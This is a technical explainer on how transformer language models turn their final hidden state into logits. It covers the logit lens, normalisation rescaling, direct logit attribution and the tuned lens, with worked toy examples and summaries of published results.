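# How the last layers of a language model correct its logits, and what logit-lens methods recover

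## How does a language model turn its last hidden state into logits?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. Each layer changes an internal vector somewhat, and after the last layer the network converts that vector into a score for every item in its vocabulary. Since 2020, researchers have tracked how the prediction forms by applying the same conversion to the vector after a middle or late layer. These early scores differ from the final ones, often even a layer or two before the end. It takes some care to say how large that late difference is and whether it concerns a few words or all of them, because one step of the conversion lets a change in one place alter every score.

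### The residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. GPT-2, a family of models from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The network first looks up a vector for each input token. In the largest GPT-2, the running example in nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, each vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers.

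At each token position the network keeps one such vector, the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer's output therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

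A layer adds to the residual stream in two stages. The attention heads act first, and they are the only parts that move information between positions. Each head takes a weighted mixture of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, multiplies it by fixed matrices, and adds the result to the current position. The heads in a layer work in parallel. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual vector has entries. Each neuron takes the dot product of its input with a fixed set of weights and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies a second fixed vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream. A given neuron therefore always adds along the same line, and the context determines only the size and sign of the addition.

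Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that modern models normalise the input of each attention or MLP block, whereas some early transformers normalised the output. Each block works on a normalised copy of the stream, but the stream itself is not normalised between blocks, so its length depends on what the blocks add. The model therefore normalises the stream once after the last block.

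### From the last vector to probabilities

The final normalisation comes in two versions. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm is a cheaper variant that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed and that models such as Llama 2 adopted. It leaves the mean alone and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

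$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in $x$, and $\gamma$ contains the learned weights, one for each entry. Zhang and Sennrich point out that if $x$ grows by some factor, its root mean square grows by the same factor, so the output does not change. (Real implementations add a tiny constant under the root, which has almost no effect on the output.) The prediction therefore depends on the direction of the last residual vector, not its length.

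Next comes the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised vector is that token's logit. Since the weights $\gamma$ only stretch individual entries, one can fold them into the matrix and call the result $W$. Writing $s(x)$ for $1/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, the whole conversion is then

$$z = s(x)\,W x$$

where $z$ is the vector of logits. In the largest GPT-2 this step makes 50,257 scores out of 1,600 numbers. No layer can set the logits one by one, then: whatever it adds moves many of them together, in a pattern that $W$ fixes.

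The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_w e^{z_w}$. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits.

Entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$, $\sum_v p_v \log (p_v / q_v)$, measures how much the two distributions differ. Both are in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping $p$ and $q$ changes its value. For this reason, the plots in *interpreting GPT* gave a misleading picture of a path from input to output, and nostalgebraist added a correction after a commenter pointed this out.

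### Reading an earlier layer

The logit lens is the idea of that post. Take the residual vector $h$ after some earlier layer and convert it as if it were the last one:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h) = s(h)\,W h$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, reach the formula by writing the model's output as a function of $h$ plus everything the remaining layers add, and then setting those additions to zero. So a logit-lens reading answers a hypothetical question: which scores would come out if all remaining layers added nothing? That is less than "what the model thinks at this layer". A token that ranks first there may lose its place later, as *PatchLens* (2026) cautions, and information that the later layers depend on may not show among the top tokens at all. (On GPT-2 the readings tend to look sensible; on several other models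 they do not.)

The final-layer correction is the model's centred output logits minus the centred lens logits at a stated late layer. Centring a set of logits means subtracting its mean over the vocabulary, which removes any shift common to all the logits. Such a shift doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. If every logit rises by 5, every exponential and the sum in the denominator grow by the same factor, $e^5$, so no probability changes. Without centring, this shift would count as a large correction to all 50,257 tokens even though the prediction is unchanged.

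Centring the logits is common. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), which studies how later components compensate when an earlier one is removed, centres the logits at every position so that a rise in the correct token's logit reflects a change specific to that token. Centring hides any equal boost to the whole vocabulary, but such a boost doesn't affect the model's predictions. Centring also helps outsiders who can't access the logits, since commercial interfaces typically return only log-probabilities, and *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) observes that centred log-probabilities equal centred logits.

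Centring makes every value relative to the average token, and a rare word fragment counts as much as "the" in that average. This has little effect on how to interpret a single token's value in a vocabulary of realistic size, but it matters in a toy vocabulary, as the example below shows.

### Splitting a correction in two

Let $h$ be the residual vector at the earlier layer and $u$ the sum of everything that the last layers add to it. The last vector is $h + u$, and the correction, before centring, is

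$$s(h+u)\,W(h+u) - s(h)\,W h$$

Since $W$ is linear, $W(h+u)$ equals $Wh + Wu$. Collecting the terms in $Wh$ gives

$$\underbrace{[\,s(h+u) - s(h)\,]\,W h}_{\text{rescaling part}} \;+\; \underbrace{s(h+u)\,W u}_{\text{written part}}$$

This is exact. Centring is also linear, so the two parts, centred separately, still add up to the centred correction.

The rescaling part is always a multiple of the logits that the lens already gave. Halving $s$ halves every logit, which has the same effect as doubling the sampling temperature, the number that every logit is divided by. Rescaling can make a prediction more or less confident, but it cannot change the order of the tokens. That order depends only on $W(h+u)$, so when a new token becomes the top prediction in the last layers, those layers must have added something to the hidden state that favours it over the old one.

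The rescaling part and the written part can both be large and still cancel, so the size of either one is a poor guide to how far the prediction moved. For example, suppose the last layers add a copy of the existing vector, so $u = h$. The length doubles and $s$ falls by half. The rescaling part is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}s(h)Wh$, the written part is $+\tfrac{1}{2}s(h)Wh$, and the correction is zero.

The division between the parts is also partly a convention. One could equally use the old scale for the written part and apply the change of scale to $h + u$ as a whole, which would give the same total but different shares. The version above has the advantage of using the scale that the model applied to its output.

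The formula also holds for LayerNorm, with mean-subtracted versions of $h$ and $u$ and with $s$ as the inverse standard deviation, because subtracting the mean of the entries is linear. The learned bias adds the same amount to both readings, so it cancels in their difference.

### Direct logit attribution

The vector $u$ is itself a sum, with one term for each attention head and each neuron in the last layers (plus, in some models, constant bias terms). The written part therefore breaks up as well. A component that adds the vector $c$ gets the credit

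$$s(h+u)\,W c$$

Researchers call this direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as an extension of the logit lens to individual components. It works for early and late layers. Under RMSNorm, the contributions of all components and the original token vector add up exactly to the output logits.

The components' contributions add up because direct logit attribution holds $s$ fixed at its value from the model's run. But $s$ depends on every component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the result as a zero-sum dynamic, in which the normalisation scales down the other components' contributions when one component's output grows, and scales them up when researchers remove a component. Direct logit attribution omits this rescaling and counts only the part of a correction that components write directly.

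### An example with three tokens

A model small enough to work out by hand shows both parts. Let the residual vector have three entries and the vocabulary three tokens. The rows of $W$ are $(1, 0, 0)$ for token A, $(0, 1, 0)$ for token B and $(0, 0, 0)$ for token C, so the third entry doesn't directly contribute to any logit. At the earlier layer, $h = (2, 1, 0)$. The mean of the squares is $5/3$, so the root mean square is 1.291 and $s(h)$ is 0.775. The table gives the lens reading at this layer and the model's output after each of two possible additions to $h$.

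| | Residual vector | $s$ | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens at the earlier layer | (2, 1, 0) | 0.775 | 1.549, 0.775, 0 | 59.8%, 27.5%, 12.7% |
| Output after adding (0, 0, 3.873) | (2, 1, 3.873) | 0.387 | 0.775, 0.387, 0 | 46.7%, 31.7%, 21.5% |
| Output after adding (0, 2, 0) | (2, 3, 0) | 0.480 | 0.961, 1.441, 0 | 33.3%, 53.9%, 12.8% |

Adding (0, 0, 3.873) changes only the third coordinate, which has zero weight in every token's row. $Wu$ is therefore zero, so the written part is zero and direct logit attribution assigns the addition no effect. But the addition doubles the vector's length, so normalization halves every logit. The ranking stays the same, while A's probability falls by 13 percentage points and the entropy rises from 0.92 to 1.05 nats. In real models, certain neurons called entropy neurons lower confidence in much the same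 way.

Adding (0, 2, 0) raises B's logit above A's. A's logit falls from 1.549 to 0.961, although the last layers wrote nothing against A, entirely because the vector is now longer and is scaled down more. B's logit gains 0.961 from the addition and loses 0.294 to the rescaling, for a net rise of 0.667.

In centred form the corrections are these:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding (0, 0, 3.873): rescaling part, and the whole correction | −0.387 | 0 | +0.387 |
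| Adding (0, 2, 0): rescaling part | −0.294 | 0 | +0.294 |
| Adding (0, 2, 0): written part | −0.320 | +0.641 | −0.320 |
| Adding (0, 2, 0): whole correction | −0.614 | +0.641 | −0.026 |

The written part is now −0.320 for both A and C because of centring. B's gain of 0.961 raised the mean of the three logits by a third of that amount, and centring subtracts this increase from every logit. With 50,257 tokens, the same gain would raise the mean by about 0.00002. Comparing A with C directly is safer here. Their written parts are equal, so rescaling alone shrank the gap between them from 1.549 to 0.961.

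The KL divergence of the lens reading from the output is 0.044 nats for the addition that has a zero dot product with every token's row, and 0.168 nats for the one that promotes B. Neither value shows whether the addition changed the token ranking, or how it did so.

### How much the attribution misses in a real model

In the example, direct logit attribution gives B a credit of 0.961 when the true effect on its logit is 0.667, and gives A zero when the true effect is −0.588. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the same kind of error in GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For each attention head, they subtracted the head's output from the last residual vector, recomputed the normalisation scale, and took the change in the correct token's logit as the head's true direct effect. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, direct logit attribution was off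 by 49% of the true effect's average size, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

They then ran the comparison on a copy of the model in which they had replaced every LayerNorm with a fixed linear map and fine-tuned the network to compensate. The error was zero. A copy with the same amount of fine-tuning and its LayerNorms intact had an error of 58%, so the error comes from dividing by a varying scale, as the algebra implies. The 49% figure is an average over the heads of all layers and was measured on raw logits. Unless the unembedding matrix is centred, part of it may come from adding the same amount to every token's logit, which doesn't change the probabilities.

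Holding the normalisation scale fixed usually leaves out much less for single neurons. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) set last-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small to their average activation, with the scale either free to change or held fixed. The effect on the model's loss was about the same either way for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but not for entropy neurons. This need not conflict with the figure for heads, because one ordinary neuron out of thousands barely changes the length of the vector, and replacing an activation with its average is milder than deleting a head's whole output.

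Direct logit attribution has two limits that correcting the scale would not remove. First, it measures a component's direct effect on the logits but not its effect through later layers, so an early head that supplies the key fact to a late MLP may get almost no credit. Second, as *IG-Lens* (2026) stresses, its attributions add up in logits but not in probabilities, because the softmax makes the effect of a logit change depend on all the other logits. Adding 1 to a token's logit raises a 50% probability to 73%, but a 1% probability to only 2.7%.

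## What does the logit lens recover, and when does it fail?

nostalgebraist tried the logit lens on the largest GPT-2 while the model predicted part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The results in *interpreting GPT* are tables with one column per token position and one row for every second layer. Each cell contains the top-ranked token at that layer, coloured by its logit, and an outline marks the cells that already match the model's final choice. (The vectors had gone through the layer norm but not the learned point-wise transformation after it, so the readings differ somewhat from the formula that later work uses.)

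In the earliest layers, the top token is sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland", and sometimes a word of roughly the right kind. After "GPT-3, an", the early candidates include "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", an early layer gives "oreceptor", and later layers settle on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token is "million" at first and a comma by the end, but the actual next word was "billion". The readings converge on the model's output whether or not it is correct.

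The intermediate predictions often converge early. In most columns of the plots, the model's final top token ranks near the top of the 50,257-token vocabulary by the middle layers, although the order among the leading candidates may still be wrong. The top token's logit tends to grow steadily from there, and the last layers make smaller adjustments. These are impressions from plots of a few passages, and the post gives no averages.

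One of the other examples doesn't fit this pattern. nostalgebraist wrote a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and cut it off just before the second "plasma". The model correctly predicts "plasma", but the word ranks poorly until the very last layers. In another text, which repeats in a loop, the repetition appears only in the upper half of the network.

### Where the input token goes

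GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up the input vectors and to compute the logits, so a reading taken before the first layer almost always returns the input token. After a single layer, the input seemed to vanish, and the reading was already closer to the final output than to the input by KL divergence. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual shift from input to output across the layers. The apparent loss of the input made the "plasma" example puzzling, since the model can't copy a rare word that it has discarded.

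The choice of measure caused part of the puzzle. The first plots showed the KL divergence of each layer's reading from the final output. This divergence was far above 30 at the input and dropped sharply after one layer. At the suggestion of two commenters, nostalgebraist also plotted the divergence from the input. The jump after the first layer remained but was much smaller. The input token often stayed at a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the first "plasma" stayed strikingly high. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later layers can copy them, but conceded that "G" and "PT" were poorly preserved at their first appearance in the GPT-3 abstract.

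A later attention head could copy even a low-ranked token if the head's weights can recover it from a direction in the vector that may have little effect on the logits.

### Why an early reading can make sense

The architecture doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will give sensible readings. As nostalgebraist points out, each layer could rotate the vector in some arbitrary way before doing anything else. Such a network could make exactly the same predictions as GPT-2, but applying the unembedding to its middle layers would produce nothing meaningful.

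Two features of GPT-2 make this unlikely. First, every layer adds to the residual stream, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to leave the existing contents as they are. The model's only unembedding is applied to the sum, so anything an early layer writes in the final format contributes directly to the output. Second, GPT-2 is trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This favours many small changes over one large one, since a single weight of 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while four weights of 1 add 4 in total. Training therefore tends to spread a computation over many layers that all use the same format.

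Belrose and colleagues tested this idea of gradual refinement on Pythia 6.9B, a model EleutherAI released in 2023. At every layer, they compared the layer's addition with the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The cosine similarity was negative at least 95% of the time, so the additions nearly always pointed toward a lower loss. The similarities were small, at most 0.05 in magnitude, but much larger than chance would produce in a space with more than eight million dimensions. They also deleted the layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial, while removing any other barely changed the model's performance. This is a milder test than the logit lens, which skips all later layers at once.

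### Models with unreadable layers

In a 2021 notebook, nostalgebraist extended the experiment to other models, and the lens failed on GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's family of GPT-3-like models. In a forum comment on the notebook, Aryaman Arora describes the lens as decent on GPT-2 models of various sizes but basically useless on GPT-Neo, where it gives extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. It works slightly better on the larger GPT-Neo models.

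nostalgebraist's remedy was to keep the last layer. Instead of sending the earlier vector $h$ straight to the unembedding, this variant first runs it through the last layer $F_L$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}^{\mathrm{ext}}(h) = s(h + F_L(h))\,W\,(h + F_L(h))$$

The variant of the logit lens that keeps the model's last layer works only partly. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to GPT-Neo-2.7B, using the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need" as the prompt, they got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. The variant also can't measure the last layer's correction, because applying it to the vector just before that layer reproduces the model's output exactly, which makes the measured correction zero by construction.

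The logit lens fails in another way on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of these models' layers, the top token is often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. On BLOOM 560M, the input token often has a very high probability. Such a reading is easy to interpret, but in BLOOM it is mostly a record of the input, whereas in GPT-2 the same formula recovers guesses about the next token. Someone who looked at a single layer would have trouble telling which it was.

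### A test for bias

Sensible top tokens don't make the whole distribution trustworthy. Belrose and colleagues therefore checked whether the lens favours some tokens systematically. Let $q_\ell(v \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that the lens at layer $\ell$ gives to token $v$ after the text $x_{<t}$, and let $p(v \mid x_{<t})$ be the model's final probability. They averaged both over all positions in a large sample of text:

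$$\bar q_\ell(v) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,q_\ell(v \mid x_{<t})\,], \qquad \bar p(v) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(v \mid x_{<t})\,]$$

The lens is unbiased if the two averages, $\bar q_\ell$ and $\bar p$, agree for every token. The KL divergence of $\bar q_\ell$ from $\bar p$, in bits, measures its bias.

This test does not penalise an early layer for having less information. A lens that returned $\bar p$ at every position would predict very poorly but have no bias. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, however, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers and persisted until the end of the network. Since each bit is a factor of two, the lens gave tokens about 16 to 32 times too little probability on average (a geometric mean, weighted by the probability the model itself gives each token). Between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, the same measure is 0.0068 bits. That is a strict standard, because training pushed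 both of those outputs toward the token frequencies of the same corpus, while nothing pushed the lens readings of GPT-Neo's middle layers toward the token frequencies of any corpus.

Belrose and colleagues kept the last layer in this measurement, so nostalgebraist's variant doesn't remove the bias. But they measured it on GPT-Neo, whose layers were already known to be hard to read, so the figure is little evidence about GPT-2. Because KL divergence is convex, the divergence between two average distributions can't exceed the average divergence at single positions. The readings of those GPT-Neo layers must therefore differ from the output by at least 4 to 5 bits on average across positions.

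They conclude that successive readings are not a belief that the model updates as evidence comes in. A rational agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a known direction, because anyone who knew the direction could bet against it and profit. I think this is right about the readings, but it doesn't explain why they shift predictably. The middle layers may encode an unbiased prediction that the lens misreads, or the later layers may add the same vector on every input. In the second case, the lens correctly shows what the model would predict without those layers, and the change they make is real but doesn't depend on the context.

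### Why the readings go wrong

Such a constant addition is itself a problem for the lens. If the later layers add some vector $m$ on average, the unembedding always receives vectors that include $m$ when the model runs normally, but the lens gives it vectors without $m$. For this reason, Belrose and colleagues call it somewhat arbitrary to replace the missing additions with zero.

A few entries of the residual vector, called rogue or outlier dimensions, also vary far more than the rest. They are unevenly distributed over the layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the layers that follow. One huge entry changes the scale of all the others through the final normalisation. If a vector has 1,600 entries of size 1 and one of them changes to 100, the root mean square rises from 1 to about 2.7, so the other 1,599 entries contribute 2.7 times less to every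 logit. The large entry adds its own column of the unembedding matrix, multiplied by about 37, which can reorder the tokens. If the later layers normally shrink that entry before the unembedding, the lens shows a distortion that never reaches the output.

The layers still differ after the outliers are removed. Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the residual vectors at each layer of Pythia 12B, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. They compared these matrices using cosine similarity, which ignores differences in overall scale. Without the two outlier dimensions, the similarity declined smoothly as the layers got further apart. The final layer's covariance often differed sharply from that of the layers just before it, which suggests that the unembedding may decode even fairly late vectors incorrectly.

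This evidence is indirect, because covariance would also change if the layers kept the same format but replaced information about the context with information about the next token.

### Changed prediction or changed encoding

When a late reading differs from the output, the remaining layers may have changed the prediction, or they may have converted an existing prediction into a form the unembedding can read. Either can happen in the three-token model from the previous section, whose unembedding reads B from the second entry and ignores the third.

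| What the last layers do | Earlier vector | Lens reading of A, B, C | Last vector | Output for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add new evidence for B | (2, 1, 0) | 59.8%, 27.5%, 12.7% | (2, 3, 0) | 33.3%, 53.9%, 12.8% |
| Move the third entry into the second | (2, 0, 3) | 56.7%, 21.7%, 21.7% | (2, 3, 0) | 33.3%, 53.9%, 12.8% |

In the second row, the model stores its evidence for B in the third entry, which the last layers always move across. All the evidence is in place before those layers run, but the lens shows A ahead until B overtakes it at the end, as in the first row.

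Splitting the correction into its rescaling part and written part doesn't help. In the second row, the vector has the same length before and after, so the rescaling part is zero and the split attributes the full 1.44 increase in B's logit to what the last layers wrote. The arithmetic is correct, but those layers only copied what the vector already contained.

It is also unclear whether GPT-2 retrieved "plasma" in its last layers, as nostalgebraist supposed, or already represented the word earlier in a form that the unembedding can't decode. Looking at more inputs can help distinguish the two, because a change of encoding applies the same map to every input, while new evidence depends on the text. The tuned lens, which trains such a map for each layer, relies on this difference.

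### The plain lens on models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the plain lens despite these problems. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) presents a toolkit for applying it to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, two families of open models. The toolkit captures vectors at four points in each layer, including after the attention heads and after the MLP, and draws heatmaps of the top tokens. Wang demonstrates it on a single prompt about the capital of France, using the older Llama-2-7B. The toolkit makes the lens easy to apply, but Wang doesn't test the readings for bias or accuracy.

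Most implementations of the logit lens run on one GPU or need several passes, which in practice restricts them to models below roughly 10 billion parameters, according to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026). But Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues had already used the lens on models with up to 72 billion parameters in *Steering off Course* (2025).

DoLa treats the gap between an earlier layer's reading and the output as a sign of factual knowledge, so it boosts tokens whose log-probability has grown most since that layer. With the best settings, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 26% to 32% for Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. On the other eight models tested, accuracy stayed the same or fell. This may be because, in the lens readings, correct and incorrect answers both have very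 low probability in the early layers and rise sharply at the same layer. A change of encoding would explain this shared jump at least as well as the recall of a fact would.

Comparing two conditions at the same layer is safer than comparing two layers, because a distortion that affects both conditions equally can't explain a difference between them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in a 28-layer model, using prompts with and without an instruction not to use a certain word. Up to layer 21, the word's probability is near zero in every case. With the instruction, the probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls when the model obeys, but keeps rising when it disobeys. Without the instruction, the probabilities for the same two groups of prompts are indistinguishable. This is decent evidence that the instruction takes effect, or fails to, in the last few layers.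 The near-zero values before layer 22 are weaker evidence that the model has not yet settled on a word, since they would also appear if the model had encoded the word in a form the logit lens can't read.

Another precaution is to compare only the possible answers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examines models that label news as real or fake by answering A or B, and finds that the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word instead of either answer. It therefore also reports the probabilities of A and B alone, rescaled to sum to one. These depend only on the difference between the two answers' logits, so a bias toward any other token does not affect them. Even with both precautions, the lens remains what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls correlational, meaning that a token it reveals may have no effect on the later layers.

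Researchers disagree about whether to use a trained lens when one is available. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, chose the tuned lens because middle layers may represent features in different subspaces from the final layer. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, chose the plain lens to study reasoning about family relations. They wanted to know how close each layer comes to a state from which the answer can be read directly, whereas a trained lens would show what each layer's state becomes after further processing. For that question, it is right to treat an answer as not yet available if the plain lens can't read it. The depth at which answers became readable differed between model families with similar architectures, which Curth and colleagues attributed to differences in training.

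Using a tuned lens instead of the plain logit lens sometimes makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can explain closed ones, repeated its analysis with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no sign of a significant effect, though with only one training run. In *LatentLens* (2026), which reads the vectors that language models receive for parts of an image, the tuned lens was 1.8 percentage points better than the plain one on one pair of models and worse on three. A different method did much better than both lenses in that paper, so agreement between the two does not prove that either is right.

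The plain lens has a more specific advantage for steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream to push the output toward some concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used lens scores to choose the layer for this in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The plain lens picked the best layer or came close on four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens did so on one. For analogies, the tuned lens chose layer 21 instead of 24, and steering there had 8% of the best layer's effect. The paper's explanation is that steering acts through the model's own unembedding, which the plain lens also measures. But at the final layer of a Qwen model, the plain lens scored 0.002 on geography questions, while the tuned lens scored 0.576.

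## Can a trained lens tell a change of coordinates from a change of prediction?

The logit lens puts zero in place of everything that the later layers would add. Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens by replacing that zero in two steps. In the first step they add a constant vector $b_\ell$, which they learn separately for each layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h + b_\ell)$$

The constant can learn whatever the later layers add on average, but it can't undo a change of encoding. When evidence for a token moves from one entry of the vector to another, the amount that moves depends on the input. The second step therefore adds a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

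$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

The matrix and the constant form the translator for that layer. The model's final normalisation and unembedding stay unchanged. In the largest GPT-2, a translator has about 2.6 million parameters, whereas a new unembedding for each layer would need about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues also tried training new unembeddings, but these needed considerably more steps and larger batches, and often predicted worse.

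Later work often writes the matrix as the identity plus a correction, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) does. When the correction and the constant are zero, the tuned lens becomes the logit lens. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tested this case to check its code and recovered the logit-lens readings.

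### Training on the model's own output

Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the translator, so as to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)\,]$$

where $p$ is the model's final distribution at a position and $q_\ell$ is the tuned lens's distribution there. The token that actually comes next in the text plays no part.

Belrose and colleagues start every translator at the identity and train it for 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Each step uses $2^{18}$ tokens, for a total of about 65 million. The learning rate falls linearly from 1.0, and they apply a small weight decay. Training a full set of translators takes under an hour on eight A40 GPUs. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* used the same number of steps and tokens in 2026. *LatentLens* followed the recipe for image positions but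 used only 1.15 million of them, which may partly explain why the tuned lens did poorly there.

### Perplexity, bias and transfer

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on the actual next token, so lower is better. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its results varied less between separately trained models. It also made GPT-Neo-2.7B readable in layers where the logit lens had failed, with much less bias toward particular tokens.

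Belrose and colleagues kept the model's last layer in the lens for GPT-Neo, so those results can't show what that layer changes. They left it out for GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and GPT-NeoX. They tried both versions on BLOOM 560M, and the tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity than the logit lens in both.

They also ran each translator on the vectors of other layers and measured the rise in loss. In Pythia 12B the rise was small overall, especially between neighbouring layers, and larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices (the rank correlation between rise and similarity was −0.78). The small rise between neighbouring layers limits how much any one layer can be changing the prediction consistently across inputs. A translator for layer 20 already includes the average effect of layer 21, so applying it to the vectors after layer 21 counts that effect twice. If the effect were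 large, the loss would rise sharply.

The translators also transferred to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues combined LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's unembedding and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna. On text like LLaMA's training data, the transferred lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. On conversations with an assistant, they found no significant difference. Fine-tuning for chat therefore seems to leave the encoding in the middle layers mostly intact. But the result doesn't show that the translators correct only for differences in encoding, since a tendency such as favouring common words could also survive fine-tuning.

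### Do the lens and the model use the same features?

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the lens depends on what the model depends on. A direction in the residual stream may correlate with the output although the later layers ignore it, and a trained probe could exploit that. Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction to test for this. They define the influence of a unit vector $v$ on a function $f$, such as the tuned lens, as

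$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\,[\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h, v)))\,]$$

Here $r(h, v)$ erases the direction $v$ by replacing the component of $h$ along $v$ with its average over the data. Setting the component to zero could produce a vector unlike any the network normally handles, which would exaggerate the effect of the erasure. The researchers find the direction with the most influence on the tuned lens, then the most influential direction orthogonal to it, and so on. They then erase each direction in the model itself, run the remaining layers and measure how much the output changes.

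At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. A spurious feature would have a large influence on the lens but little on the model, and no direction showed this pattern. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential directions shifted its output by at least 0.002 bits. One likely reason is that the researchers erased each direction at all positions at once. Later attention heads carry the effects between positions, while the lens processes each position separately.

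"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether changing a hidden vector affects the lens reading and the model's output in the same way. In Pythia 160M, it replaces the part of the vector that lies in the ten most influential directions with the same part from another input. It then compares the two resulting changes using a cosine similarity that gives rare tokens little weight. The changes agree better at later layers, and at every layer they agree somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

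The lens readings also track how difficult an example is. For eleven multiple-choice tasks, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stops changing and the training step at which the model settled on its answer. Answers to examples that the model learned later in training tended to settle at later layers. This correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on eight of the tasks.

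This is good evidence that the lens reads features the model uses, but it doesn't show what the later layers do with them. Erasing the evidence for a token damages the output whether those layers would have copied it into another entry or computed something new from it.

### Splitting the correction with a tuned lens

Let $z$ be the output logits, and let $z^{\mathrm{LL}}$ and $z^{\mathrm{TL}}$ be the logit-lens and tuned-lens readings at some late layer, all centred. The final-layer correction is then

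$$z - z^{\mathrm{LL}} = \underbrace{(z^{\mathrm{TL}} - z^{\mathrm{LL}})}_{\text{predictable part}} + \underbrace{(z - z^{\mathrm{TL}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The training loss determines what "predictable" means here. At its minimum, no small change to $A_\ell$ or $b_\ell$ can reduce the loss. If we ignore the final normalisation, which complicates the derivatives, this gives two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,W^\top (p - q_\ell)\,] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[\,W^\top (p - q_\ell)\,h^\top\,] = 0$$

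The condition on the left explains the low bias because, for the largest GPT-2, it forces the average error in the probabilities to zero in 1,600 combinations of tokens. That is fewer than the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, so some bias toward individual tokens can remain. The condition on the right makes the error, mapped back through the unembedding, uncorrelated with every entry of $h$.

The remainder is therefore roughly what no linear function of this position's vector can predict. It includes information that later attention heads copy from other positions and non-linear functions of the vector that later MLPs compute. It may also include encodings that no affine map can undo and any error that remains after 250 training steps.

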